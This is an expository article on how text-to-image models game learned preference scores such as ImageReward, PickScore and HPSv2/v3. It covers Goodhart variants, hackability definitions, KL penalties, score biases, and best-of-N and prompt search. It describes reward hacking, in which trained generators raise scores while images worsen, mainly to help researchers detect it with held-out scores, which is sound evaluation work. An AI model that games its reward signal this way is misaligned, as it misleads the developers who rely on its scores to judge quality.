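# Gaming of text-to-image preference scores, and how to test whether a gain carries over to other scores

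## What the scores are for and what it means to game one

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A preference score is a rating of such a picture by a separate neural network trained on human choices between images. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are three widely used examples. An aesthetic predictor, such as the one from the open-data group LAION, rates how attractive a picture is without seeing the prompt. Developers use both kinds of score in place of human raters. They train and tune image models to raise the scores, and report them in results tables to show that a model has improved. But a score can rise while the pictures get worse, and the results table does not show when this has happened.

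### From noise and a prompt to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both start from an image of pure random noise and clean it up in small steps. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the flow version. A text encoder turns the prompt into a vector $c$. At each step the network takes the current noisy image $x_i$, a time $t_i$ and $c$, and outputs a velocity $v_\theta$, which fixes the line between the current image and the average of the noise-free images consistent with it. The sampler then moves a short way along that line:

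$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1}-t_i)\,v_\theta(x_i; t_i, c)$$

Time runs from 1 (all noise) to 0 (the finished picture). In a diffusion model, the network typically predicts the noise in the image, and the sampler removes some of it at each step.

The network learns to do this from captioned pictures. In the training loss given in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), each example is a blend of random noise and a real image. The loss is the squared error in the velocity the network predicts for that blend, so it doesn't measure whether anyone would like the resulting image.

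Nor does the plain procedure follow the prompt very closely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the prompt at random, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. During sampling they compute both predictions and combine them. In the form that *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) uses,

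$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x,\varnothing)\big)$$

where $\epsilon(x,c)$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon(x,\varnothing)$ the prediction without it, and $s$ the guidance scale. The bracket is what the prompt contributes, and $s$ multiplies it. At $s=1$ the formula gives back the ordinary prompted prediction. Ho and Salimans write the same thing with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$, so "no guidance" is 0 in their paper and 1 in many others, which is worth checking before comparing two papers' settings. Raising the scale buys a closer match to the prompt at the cost of variety, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains.

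Classifier-free guidance replaced classifier guidance, which steered the picture with gradients from an image classifier. Ho and Salimans observed that this steering can be read as an adversarial attack on the classifier. The standard quality metrics of the day were also built on classifiers, so they asked whether classifier guidance did well on those metrics simply because it was fooling them.

### Why learned scores replaced human raters

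Human judgement is what matters, but it is scarce. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call true human preferences "expensive, noisy, and hard to observe". Reinforcement learning makes the shortage severe. GRPO, a common method, generates a group of images for each prompt and rewards each one relative to its group, so a person or a program has to rate every image throughout training.

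A learned score gets round this by collecting the human votes once. The data are triples of a prompt, the image people preferred and the image they passed over. A common way to fit them is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, reports a model fitted to about 5 million vote pairs on images from more than 100 generators. The fitted network can then rate any number of new pictures, but its scores are extrapolations when the pictures are unlike any that people voted on.

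### A target and a piece of evidence

A score can be used as a target or as evidence. As a target, it determines which images a procedure favours. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score, and the other is to update the generator's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. A model whose score is used as a target is a reward model, and that score is the optimised score. As evidence, a score appears in a results table. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, lists PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score among its evaluation metrics.

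The same score cannot be used both to optimise a model and to evaluate it. If a score were only normally distributed random noise, the highest-scoring of 16 pictures would on average score about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, even though it was no better than the other fifteen. Real scores are not pure noise, but optimising one raises it whether the procedure has found better pictures or a flaw in the scoring network, so the rise alone does not show which happened.

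It can help to judge the result with a held-out score, one that played no part in training, model selection or tuning. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the training reward measures whether the requested text appears legibly in the picture, and the held-out evaluators include HPSv3, a later relative of HPSv2. Cross-metric transfer is the degree to which a gain on the optimised score also appears on held-out scores. It needs watching over a whole run because it can change during training. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the optimised score and held-out PickScore rose together early in training, but PickScore later stalled or fell.

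Whether a score is held out depends on the experiment. PickScore is the held-out judge in that paper, but *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses it as a training target. The condition "played no part" also rules out indirect use. In *GARDO*, a training method for image models, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) never optimise ImageReward directly, but they use it during training to decide which images to penalise. By that condition, ImageReward is not held out for a model trained this way.

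### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control the outcome. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

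In the *regressional* case, the measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting on the measure also selects on the error. If you rank 16 pictures by PickScore, the top one will probably be good, but part of its lead will come from error in the score.

In the *extremal* case, optimisation pushes into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Among ordinary pictures, people may well tend to prefer those with richer colour. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image model on HPS, and its images gained vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then became over-saturated and unrealistic.

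In a *causal* failure, the measure and the goal are correlated, but acting on the measure does not move the goal. The reward model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* gave higher scores to pictures with people in them, and the trained generator sometimes added people when the prompt had not asked for any. This would be a causal failure if pictures of people had won votes for some other reason, such as being better made, but that explanation is a guess.

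In the *adversarial* case, someone with different goals games the measure. For example, a company that knows a leaderboard ranks by HPSv2 could choose its sampling settings to raise its HPSv2 score. An image generator in training doesn't intend to game the score, so any adversary in this field is a person.

The regressional and extremal variants matter most for preference scores, and they have different consequences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of language models, work out the regressional case. If true quality $G$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, and the score is $M = G + Z$, then the expected quality of something with score $m$ is

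$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + (m-\mathbb{E}[M])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of any lead in the score reflects real quality. That fraction shrinks as the score gets noisier but stays positive, so under these assumptions a higher score always means at least somewhat higher quality. However, Gao and colleagues found that their stand-in for true quality rose at first and then fell while the optimised score kept climbing. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal variant. Learned image rewards have the same weakness, since they are accurate only within the distribution of their training data, as He and colleagues note.

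The reassuring result depends on very large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) keeps the simple "goal plus error" model but gives the error a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality. Among the very top scorers, a higher score then goes with lower quality. So a fall in quality does not by itself prove that the generator has moved beyond familiar kinds of pictures, because a few wildly overrated pictures would also cause it. Mild measurement error is a reason to discount a reported gain, but heavy-tailed error or a move to unfamiliar pictures can mean that quality fell while the score rose.

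### When a proxy counts as hackable

The formal definitions come from reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called a policy, $\pi$; here it is the image generator. The true objective is $R$, the proxy (the preference score) is $\tilde R$, and $J(\pi, R)$ is the average of $R$ over the images $\pi$ produces.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. Being unhackable is therefore a very strict requirement. Over the full set of stochastic policies, a pair meets it only if both functions order all policies identically or one of them is constant. No preference score will meet this requirement, so failing it reveals little about any particular score.

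Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to a starting point instead. Their proxy must first deserve the name: it has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. (The negative of the true reward fails this condition. Optimising it would be a disaster, but nobody would say that a reasonable measure had been gamed.) Such a proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it does worse than the base policy on the true reward. He and colleagues carry the second condition over to image generation, with the pretrained reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the base:

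$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

Maximizing the score may produce worse images than those from the original model.

This definition is too narrow to cover everything that should worry someone reading a results table. It concerns only the policy with the highest possible score, which an actual training run may never reach. It also compares that policy's quality only with the starting model's. If training first improves the pictures and then loses half of that improvement while the score keeps rising, the final model is still better than the reference. No reward hacking has occurred in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, even though the last part of the reported gain came as the pictures got worse. A more useful everyday concept is exploitation, which means raising a score without raising the quality it stands for. The literature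 also calls this "reward hacking" and "overoptimisation", often loosely. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses a working definition for images, in which scores increase but people judge the images to be worse.

### The KL penalty

If a score is trustworthy near the images it was fitted on, the obvious precaution is to stay near them. The KL penalty does this by charging the generator for moving its output distribution away from that of the reference model. Training maximises

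$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and $\beta$ sets the price.

The penalty limits how far scoring errors can shift the generator, but it does not detect those errors. The best distribution under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each image $x$ by $\exp(\tilde R(x)/\beta)$, then rescales. If the reference model would produce two images equally often, and their scores differ by 0.1 with $\beta = 0.05$, the trained model will produce the higher-scoring image about 7.4 times as often ($e^2$). This happens whether the 0.1 reflects real quality or a mistake by the scoring network.

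A KL penalty can still make a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on a language model, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The base model had a true reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy with no penalty lowered that to 9.16, while training with a well-chosen penalty raised it to 16.81. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected true quality much as stopping the run early would have, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. For image models, He and colleagues note two drawbacks: the penalty slows learning, and it ties the generator to a reference model that is itself usually mediocre.

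### Whose judgement is the true objective?

All these definitions take the true objective $R$ as given, but for images it isn't, because people differ in taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on learning individual users' preferences, describes HPSv2 and PickScore as population-level signals and notes that they may rank the same images differently because they were fitted to different sets of votes. A disagreement between them might therefore be a sign of exploitation, or only of a difference in taste between the two groups of voters. Votes can also fail to reflect what the voters want. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who choose options that only appear to match their intent.

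People disagree about whether a drift towards anime style is a loss, but nearly everyone counts a structural artefact as a fault unless they asked for it. Structural artefacts are faults of form, such as a duplicated limb or two fused objects. A finding that people preferred some images therefore can't settle anything unless we know who those people were and what question they answered. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* reports a human evaluation with carefully chosen questions, which judged the accuracy of text in the picture separately from visual quality, but the annotator was one of the paper's authors.

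## How each score is built and what it favours

A preference score is made by taking a network that already relates images to text and training it further on human votes. The score can detect only what the network lets it detect, and it reproduces the taste of the people who voted. Older scores start from CLIP or BLIP, two fairly small image-text models, while newer ones start from vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images.

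### From CLIP to vision-language models

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Its training pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's, so it uses no human votes. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) explains that the LAION aesthetic predictor uses only CLIP's image encoder and adds a small network that outputs a rating from 1 to 10. The predictor was trained on people's ratings of single pictures, both photographs and generated images.

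ImageReward and PickScore learned from comparisons instead. In *ImageReward* (2023), expert annotators rated pictures for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. Their rankings for 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 pairs. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts written by users of the image generator Stable Diffusion. PickScore learned from votes by the general public. According to *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024), visitors to the Pick-a-Pic web application chose the better of two images from generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.05 and Stable Diffusion XL.

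To build HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 57 contractors, seven of whom checked the others' work (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023). The training set contains 107,515 groups of four images, each group ranked by one labeller. Each ranking yields six pairs, so the resulting 645,090 pairs are not independent votes. The images came from CogView2, DALL·E 2, two versions of Stable Diffusion, and COCO, a set of captioned photographs.

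*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and added a small network that turns its output into a score. The dataset, HPDv3, keeps HPSv2's prompts and adds images from newer generators, high-quality photographs, and choices that Midjourney users made on Discord. Outside the Midjourney part, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair, and only pairs with high agreement went into training. When Ma and colleagues trained both models under the same conditions, CLIP predicted 63.5% of the choices in HPDv3's test set and Qwen2-VL-7B predicted 76.9%.

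*HPSv3++* (2026) starts from a version of HPSv3 built on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Its 212,000 new pairs contain only images from one generator, Qwen-Image, because reinforcement learning also compares images from one generator. Human annotators labelled the pairs, but the pipeline discarded a label if both HPSv3 and a separate vision-language model disagreed with it. A further training stage used unlabelled images from reinforcement learning runs. The model takes the stage of the reinforcement learning run as an extra input, so two HPSv3++ scores are comparable only if both used the same value for that input.

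UnifiedReward uses yet another vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

The table gives the percentage of human choices that each score predicts on four test sets. The figures for UnifiedReward come from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, those for HPSv3++ from the HPSv3++ paper, and the rest from Ma and colleagues. The typical values, except those for HPSv3, come from *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which measured them on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

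| Score | Backbone | Training data | Sees prompt | Scale and typical value | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | Captioned pictures, no votes | Yes | Cosine; about 0.34 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP, image encoder only | Ratings of single photographs and generated images | No | 1 to 10; about 6.6 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
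| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 pairs; expert annotators; Stable Diffusion images | Yes | Real number; about 1 | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 pairs; web users; four generators | Yes | Real number; about 22 | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 645,000 pairs; contractors; four generators and photographs | Yes | Cosine × 100; about 28 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
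| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million pairs in HPDv3; screened annotators and Midjourney users; 16 generators and photographs | Yes | Unbounded; generator averages from −0.2 to 10.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL-8B | HPDv3 plus 212,000 pairs; human annotators; Qwen-Image | Yes | Unbounded; depends on the training stage entered | 66.0 | 70.5 | – | 86.7 |
| UnifiedReward | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | – | Yes | – | 63.8 | – | 83.1 | 72.0 |

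For comparison, Wu and colleagues found that two people agreed on 65.3% of the pairs in the ImageReward test set and 78.1% of those in the HPD v2 test set. Several scores match the ImageReward figure, so a one-point lead on that set means little. Repeat measurements of the same score also differ by about a point. PickScore gets 61.6% on the ImageReward set in Ma and colleagues' table, 62.7% in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* and 62.9% in Wu and colleagues'. HPSv2's 83.3% on HPD v2 is probably slightly inflated, because its developers chose the training settings by accuracy on that test set.

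HPD v2 is also an easy test, because many of its pairs compare a strong generator with a weak one. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 93% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the older GLIDE, but on only 65% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4. The LAION predictor gets 76.8% of HPD v2 pairs right without seeing the prompt, which is more than ImageReward gets right when it sees the prompt. Pairs used to check whether fine-tuning has improved a model are usually harder, because the tuned model and the original make similar images.

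### What the pairwise loss fixes and what it leaves open

The Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section gives each vote, for image $x_w$ over image $x_l$ on prompt $c$, the probability $\sigma(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the negative logarithm gives a sum to minimise:

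$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)$$

Wu and colleagues write HPSv2's loss as a divergence between the label and a softmax over the two images' scores. When one image is the definite winner, the loss reduces to the same formula.

To see what the loss pins down, take a pair for which a fraction $p$ of voters choose image A, and let $\Delta$ be A's lead in score. The average loss per vote is

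$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, or $\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 75% majority therefore corresponds to a lead of about 1.1. If the vote is unanimous there is no best value: the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and the final gap depends on when training stops.

A gain in HPSv2 can be roughly converted into a predicted preference rate. During training, HPSv2 divides the cosine by a learned temperature. If that temperature is close to 0.01, as is usual for CLIP, a one-point lead on the 100-point scale corresponds to a prediction that 73% of people would prefer the image. Ba and colleagues report HPSv2 scores without the factor of 100, and in their experiment, tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on HPSv2 raised the score from 0.277 to 0.282. That is half a point, or a predicted preference of about 62%, so a change in the third decimal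 place isn't necessarily negligible. However, this is only a prediction, and it comes from the same score that the tuning optimised.

The loss contains only differences between images for the same prompt. Add any quantity $b(c)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels:

$$\big[r(x_w,c)+b(c)\big]-\big[r(x_l,c)+b(c)\big]=r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)$$

The votes therefore don't determine how a good picture of a teapot should score against a good picture of a dragon. On HPSv3's benchmark, Ma and colleagues report that the generator Flux-dev averages 11.70 on prompts about characters and 9.39 on design prompts. Its overall average is 10.43, against 8.20 for the older Stable Diffusion XL. Changing the mix of prompts could move an average by as much as changing the generator, so averages are comparable only on the same prompts.

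Likewise, if no chain of comparisons connects two groups of images, we can add a constant to every score in one group without changing the loss. The score for an image unlike any that people compared is therefore an extrapolation that depends on the backbone, the training procedure and the most similar images they did compare.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* shows that two versions of a reward model can be almost equally accurate on one test set and differ widely on another. Both versions use a diffusion backbone and were trained on HPDv3, one on clean images only and the other on images with varying amounts of added noise, using a loss adjusted for that noise. On HPDv3's own test set, the clean-image version was 74.4% accurate and the noisy-image version 75.0%. On HPD v2, they scored 59.2% and 82.1%.

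HPSv3 modifies the loss to handle inconsistent voters. For each image it predicts a mean and a spread instead of a single number, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both spreads. A wide spread moves the prediction towards 50%, so a mistaken label adds less to the loss. Ma and colleagues found that this added 0.6 points of accuracy on HPDv3 and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic. The change does not help with pictures outside the dataset.

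### Which scores are related

Agreement between two scores is weak evidence if they are likely to make the same mistakes. Several of the eight share a backbone, data, or both:

- CLIPScore, the LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all use CLIP, in versions of different sizes. ImageReward uses BLIP, although *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* lists it under CLIP. HPSv3 and HPSv3++ use successive Qwen models.
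- ImageReward and HPSv2 both drew prompts from DiffusionDB, and HPSv3 inherited HPSv2's.
- ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all learned partly or entirely from images made by versions of Stable Diffusion.
- HPSv3++ started from an HPSv3 model, and HPSv3 also helped to filter its labels.
- The LAION predictor helped to build HPDv3. To mark the upper end of quality, Ma and colleagues kept only the photographs with the top 10% of aesthetic scores in each category, 57,759 in all. Stable Diffusion's developers had used the same predictor to clean their training data.

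HPSv2, HPSv3 and HPSv3++ are best treated as one family. PickScore and HPSv3 are a better pair for testing whether a gain carries over, since they have different backbones and mostly different voters. However, Ma and colleagues report that HPDv3 has 1.17 million pairs but say they trained HPSv3 on 1.5 million. Anyone who needs HPSv3 to be independent of another dataset should find out where the remaining pairs came from. UnifiedReward's training data need the same check.

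### The scoring paradox

For the prompt "a cat on a chair", many people would prefer an image of a cat on a chair in a sunlit room full of books to one against a blank wall, but CLIPScore may well score the first image lower. Ba and colleagues call this the scoring paradox and claim that CLIP- and BLIP-based preference models inherit it.

Their explanation splits the information in an image $v$ into a part shared with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and a part that the text does not mention, $I(v|t)$. They then approximate the cosine as

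$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Extra detail appears only in the denominator, so it lowers the score. With $I(t)=1$, an image with 0.8 units of shared information and 0.8 of extra detail scores about 0.63. If the shared part rises to 0.9 and the extra detail to 2.1, the score falls to 0.52, even though the image now covers more of the prompt. The formula is best read as an analogy, because CLIP's training doesn't guarantee that its cosines measure information this way.

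To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model enrich short prompts, then generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The richer prompts clearly lowered CLIPScore (from 0.340 to 0.326), BLIP's matching score (0.831 to 0.757) and ImageReward (0.955 to 0.914). HPSv2 (0.277 to 0.276) and PickScore (22.03 to 22.01), the two CLIP models trained on the largest sets of votes, barely changed. The LAION predictor rose from 6.56 to 6.78, as one might expect, since it doesn't compare the image with the prompt.

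A lower score for unrequested detail is also not necessarily a mistake. A user who wants a plain product shot has reason to mind added books. Ba and colleagues assume that the richer image is better, and they built this assumption into the labels of their dataset, Pick-High. They took 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, each with one image that people had chosen and one that they had rejected. For each prompt, they generated a third image with an enriched prompt and a more recent generator, and ranked it above the other two.

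They trained two new scores partly on these labels. ICT is a fine-tuned CLIP that should not penalise extra detail, and HP judges the image alone. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports accuracies on Pick-a-Pic and Pick-High combined of 60.3% for CLIP, 72.9% for HPSv2, 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP, and on that basis classes ICT and HP as strong reward models. It leaves out PickScore, which got 79.0% in the original paper. The original also breaks the figures down by type of pair:

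| Score | Chosen over rejected (human votes) | Enriched over chosen (assumed) | Enriched over rejected (assumed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 50.9 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 |
| ICT | 64.7 | 100 | 100 |
| HP | 65.0 | 100 | 100 |

On the pairs that people judged, ICT and HP do about as well as plain CLIP and worse than HPSv2 and PickScore, though PickScore has an advantage here because Pick-a-Pic is its own dataset. The high averages come from the other two columns, where a perfect score only requires recognising an image from the enriched set. I would not read 88.5% as evidence that HP matches human taste better than PickScore does.

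Some human evidence supports Ba and colleagues. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred images from an HP-tuned generator to the untuned generator's 71% of the time, and to a PickScore-tuned generator's 62% of the time. This supports HP as a training target under those conditions, but it doesn't establish that HP is accurate.

### Styles, colours and subjects

The prompts used to build a score lean towards particular styles. ImageReward's prompts come from DiffusionDB, where Wu and colleagues found that about 15% of prompts name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% include "artstation", the name of a website for digital artists. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove the style words, though they acknowledge that logos and graphic design are still under-represented. Pick-a-Pic repeats some prompts heavily. Those that appear more than 50 times make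 up 4.7% of its distinct prompts but 34.9% of its examples.

The choice of annotators can also affect what a score favours. Wu and colleagues describe the HPSv2 annotators as average people without training in art. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues admitted only annotators who matched the choices of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. A difference between HPSv2 and HPSv3 could therefore partly reflect the difference between ordinary and professional taste.

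Colour is the best-documented bias in these papers. When Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on PickScore, they saw more detail but distorted colour and style. Tuning on HPSv2 mainly changed the tone, and tuning on ImageReward changed little. Ma and colleagues also got over-saturated images when they used PickScore to pick the best image in each of several rounds of refinement. Both groups were promoting a rival score, so their visual impressions deserve some caution. But Ba and colleagues also ran GenEval, an automated test of whether requested objects, counts and colours appear. Its colour result fell from 0.80 to 0.74 after tuning on PickScore and was roughly unchanged, at 0.81, after tuning on HPSv2. The bias is probably not peculiar to PickScore, since Hong and colleagues' HPS-trained model, described in the previous section, also drifted towards vivid colour. Preference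 scores can also favour strong prompt guidance, which changes colour and contrast.

There is less evidence that scores favour particular subjects. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports that a reward model trained on HPDv3 gave higher scores to pictures with people in them. HPSv3 was trained on the same data, and for each of the five top-ranked generators in its benchmark, the category with the highest average score is characters. This may reflect the same bias, but it could equally come from the prompt-level offset $b(c)$. The loss doesn't determine that offset, so category averages can't show which explanation is right. A better test would score images with and without an extra person for the same prompt.

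Input resolution limits which details can affect a score. HPSv3 was trained on images shrunk to 448 × 448 pixels, while many generators produce 1024 × 1024 images, so a small malformed hand may barely change the score.

### Why accuracy on a test set does not establish robustness

Test pairs usually come from the same generators and the same kind of voters as the training pairs. When they don't, accuracy can fall sharply, as the table shows. Between HPD v2 and HPDv3, PickScore falls from 79.8% to 65.6% and ImageReward from 74.0% to 58.6%, while CLIP ends up slightly below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Harder pairs may explain some of this. Nobody had optimised these pictures against any of the scores, and optimisation moves pictures even further from the training data, in whatever direction raises the score.

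Accuracy also gives every pair the same weight and ignores the size of an error. Suppose a score is perfect except that it wildly overrates one image in a thousand. A random test pair contains such an image about 0.2% of the time, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, well within the variation between repeat measurements. But if you generate 1,000 images and keep the one with the highest score, you have a 63% chance of keeping an overrated image, because that is the chance that the batch contains at least one. Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to this flaw, because it makes whatever scored well more common in later batches.

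*HPSv3++* argues that a fixed reward model also becomes less able to separate good images from bad as training goes on. It measured the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within groups of images for the same prompt, and found that it fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during a run. However, the images were also becoming more alike, which would narrow the spread even if the scores were perfectly accurate. The spread of HPSv3++'s own scores grew from 1.23 to 2.67, but its training rewards a wider spread. On a fixed set of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, just entering a later training stage raised the spread from 0.72 to 1.05, so a wider spread is not evidence of better judgement.

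*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tuned a generator on CLIP alone. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, while HPSv2 had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. ICT and HP moved in opposite directions even though their reported accuracy is nearly the same. This may be because ICT's training labels for the older images are themselves CLIP similarities, capped at a threshold, which makes ICT a poor independent check on anything tuned to CLIP.

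Accuracy still has some value. In *HPSv3++*, 12 annotators used 100 prompts to compare Qwen-Image models trained in the same way on HPSv3 and on HPSv3++. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time, which fits its higher accuracy. But such a comparison only shows which score worked better as a target for one generator after a given amount of training. Either score might still fail under longer training or a more aggressive search, and a test set of ordinary images can't show when that would happen.

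## How scores get pushed up, and why the images get worse

Methods of raising a score need different amounts of information about it. Picking the best of several images requires only their ranking, while reinforcement learning requires a number for each image. Backpropagation also uses the score's gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the score. Selection doesn't change the generator, but training changes its weights and can make it produce images that the original would almost never have made.

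### Picking the best of N

The simplest way to raise the score is to generate N images for a prompt and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose the score is quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. With N = 100, the highest score is on average 2.51 standard deviations, or about 3.55, above the mean. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average half of that gain, about 1.77, is quality.

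| N | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in quality if picked by true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this model, the error removes about 29% of the possible improvement at every N, but quality keeps rising. If the images get worse as the score rises, one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. The first section gave two possible causes, heavy-tailed errors and extrapolation to unfamiliar images. Extrapolation is the more common explanation. The errors on unfamiliar images can all be in the same direction.

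A single round of selection limits how far the score can be exploited, because the winner is one of N ordinary draws and no image becomes more than N times as likely as before. This also limits the benefit, since selection works only if the generator already makes high-scoring images often enough, as Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*. When best-of-100 selection exploits the score, it therefore picks an image that the generator already produces occasionally and that the score overrates.

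Repeated selection removes the limit. Some methods generate images, discard those with low scores or give them less weight, fine-tune the generator on the resulting set, and repeat. If the generator learned each selected set perfectly, keeping the top tenth for three rounds would be equivalent to keeping the top thousandth of the original images. The HPSv3 developers also used several rounds of selection when they got over-saturated images with PickScore.

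### Searching over prompts and starting noise

Rewriting the prompt can also raise a score without touching the generator. A method called Promptist trains a language model to do this. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, give its reward, which compares an image $i_x$ made from the original prompt $x$ with an image $i_y$ made from the rewritten one:

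$$r = \big[g_{\text{aes}}(i_y)-g_{\text{aes}}(i_x)\big]+\min\big(20\,g_{\text{CLIP}}(x,i_y)-5.6,\;0\big)$$

The first term is the gain on the LAION aesthetic predictor. The second penalises images that match the original prompt poorly, but the penalty is zero once the CLIP similarity reaches 0.28. Above that, only the aesthetic predictor matters, and it doesn't take the prompt as input. A KL penalty keeps the new prompts close to natural language.

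Yun and colleagues found that Promptist tended to add similar phrases to the end of every prompt, and that the resulting images looked alike. They blamed reward maximisation and switched to a method meant to sample each prompt with probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r/\beta)$. But that distribution is also the optimum of Promptist's objective, and the first version of their method collapsed to similar prompts too. They traced this collapse to inactive neurons and to a reward given only when the prompt is complete. At least part of the sameness therefore seems to come from the training process rather than the objective.

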